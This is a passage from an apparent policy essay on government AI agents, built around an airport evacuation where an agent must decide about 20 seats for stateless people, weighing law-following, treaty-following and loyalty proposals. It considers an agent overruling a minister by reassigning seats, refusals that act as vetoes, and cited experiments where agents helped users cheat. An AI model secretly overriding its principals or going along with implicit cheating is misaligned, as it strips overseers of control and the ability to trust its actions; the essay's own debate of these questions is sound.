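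It might even make their position worse. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a developer who imposes its own idea of harmlessness on an agent can interfere with the loyalty the agent owes its principal, and that an agent should be loyal except where an action would break the law. If stranding people in war zones were legal, training a model not to do it would count as disloyal. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the limits on Claude raised much the same issue.

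### Law-following agents

O'Keefe and colleagues want governments' AI agents to be loyal only within the law, refusing illegal orders. They argue that the law is a more legitimate constraint than a developer's values, because people disagree less about what counts as a source of law than of ethics, and courts can settle disputes about what the law means. They add that laws in a republic need the support of elected representatives, whereas AI developers are a small and unusual group. They cite the 2024 controversy over Google's image generator, which produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 because the company had tried to make its images more varied.

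The 40 stateless people had no say in electing those representatives. A law's popular support is a good reason for citizens to accept it, but it doesn't show that the law treats outsiders fairly. If an evacuation statute always put citizens first, a law-following agent would carry out the 80–20 plan without objection. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that obeying the law is always enough, or that agents should never reason about morality themselves.

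For foreigners, the better argument for law-following agents may be practical. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, explain why the threat of punishment restrains governments only weakly. Officials often have immunity from lawsuits, their employers may pay any damages, and a president may pardon them. A foreigner abroad would also have to sue in a distant court, so he has more to gain than most citizens from an agent that refuses illegal orders. Many laws, such as those against murder, protect foreigners and stateless people too.

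Strict obedience could also hurt the stateless people. Suppose a regulation bars anyone without a valid passport from boarding. A human officer with shells landing nearby would probably let the stateless people board anyway. An agent that followed the regulation's wording would fly 80 citizens out and leave 20 seats empty. The workshop discussed this kind of problem, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that agents should probably not obey every law perfectly. They also ask whether an agent should follow a rule's wording or its purpose. If the passport rule exists to control ordinary travel, an agent that followed its purpose could let the stateless people board and leave officials to settle their status after landing.

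### Treaty-following agents

*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to international agreements. A state's agents would obey its instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Other states could then rely on the treaty without trusting every later minister or inspecting every operation. Under the proposal, an agent's actions would legally count as those of the state that deployed it, which fits Erskine's view that responsibility stays with the state.

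*Treaty-Following AI* bases its account's claim to legitimacy on the consent of states. It acknowledges that outsiders may find some treaties unjust and that mere compliance may be too low a standard. It focuses on new treaties about AI and leaves the extension to human rights treaties for later work.

Treaties would give foreigners a say that domestic law does not, because their own governments help to write them. Norway, for example, could negotiate limits on how American AI agents treat Norwegians. But stateless people have no government to negotiate for them, so they must rely on treaties that protect everyone or that states have made on their behalf. The two United Nations conventions on statelessness do not require a state to fly stateless people out of a foreign war, so an agent could leave 20 of them at the airport and still comply with both.

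Law-following and treaty-following agents might also miss wrongs that nobody has openly ordered. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people got AI agents to cheat for them without explicitly telling them to. The agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human helpers did. A minister could similarly tell the evacuation agent to minimize complaints from voters. The agent might then board all the citizens first, and the minister could truthfully deny having ordered it.

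Some participants at the workshop considered a broader alternative, in which an agent would owe duties to many groups at once, possibly including "the general public". If that public included people outside the country, the agent would have to consider the stateless passengers even when no law protected them. But it would also have to decide how much weight to give each group's interests, which is normally a job for politicians.

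### Overruling the minister

Suppose the minister orders the agent to board citizens first, and the agent gives the 20 disputed seats to stateless people instead. On the figures above, it has probably saved about 10 lives. It has also replaced an elected government's priorities with its own, though it doesn't answer to parliament as the minister does. If the same model also handled visas and aid, one small change in how it weighed people's interests would amount to a new foreign policy that nobody had voted for.

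People who like the result in this case should still worry about the method, because an agent that is allowed to correct a minister's unfairness could also impose its own. GPT-4o, for example, ranks lives by country in a way that no government chose.

Goodin's theory does not require the agent to take over, because it leaves who is responsible for whom to another forum, where the agent can raise the question. The agent could report that boarding citizens first will leave 20 people with no escape, that 20 citizens could take the ship at very little risk, and that the minister has 40 minutes to change the order. Reporting this isn't disloyal. Cheong and colleagues note that a human agent has a duty to tell her principal about material facts, and a minister who thinks everyone at the airport is a citizen is plainly missing one of those facts.

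The agent could also decline to issue the order and return it to an official, who could issue it herself. Unlike changing the passenger list, this leaves the government to decide who flies. Similarly, a civil servant can ask a colleague to take over a deportation case without usurping anyone's authority, as she would if she secretly altered the file.

Refusing a task can still do harm. An agent that stopped work an hour before takeoff might leave all 100 seats empty, so it should board the 80 people whose places nobody disputes and leave only the other 20 seats to officials. A refusal also becomes a veto if no official still knows how to fill a plane. If every copy of a model refused the same orders, its developer would in effect hold that veto. A government that wants to keep its authority therefore needs staff who can do the work without the agent. An agent should refuse only over serious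 wrongs, and report lesser concerns while it keeps working.

The agent can also influence ministers through its reports, because it selects which facts to include. If it reported every disadvantage to every foreigner, officials would soon stop reading. It could instead report whenever an order would expose people to grave danger and no state was effectively protecting them. The agent can apply that test without deciding how much a citizen's life should count compared with a foreigner's.

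The best arrangement is probably to let the government decide how much priority citizens get and to use Goodin's theory to decide what the agent must look for and report. A minister who agrees with Miller could accept this, because she can't weigh duties to outsiders that she doesn't know about. It would also be hard to accuse the agent of usurpation, a charge that would better fit an agent that put citizens first without being told to.

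Orders to harm people need a stricter rule. Suppose the minister tells the agent to lock the terminal doors so that the stateless people can't reach another country's plane. This order goes beyond sharing out the government's own seats, and neither Miller nor Goodin lets a state harm foreigners to favor its citizens. The agent should refuse, whatever value of k the government has chosen.
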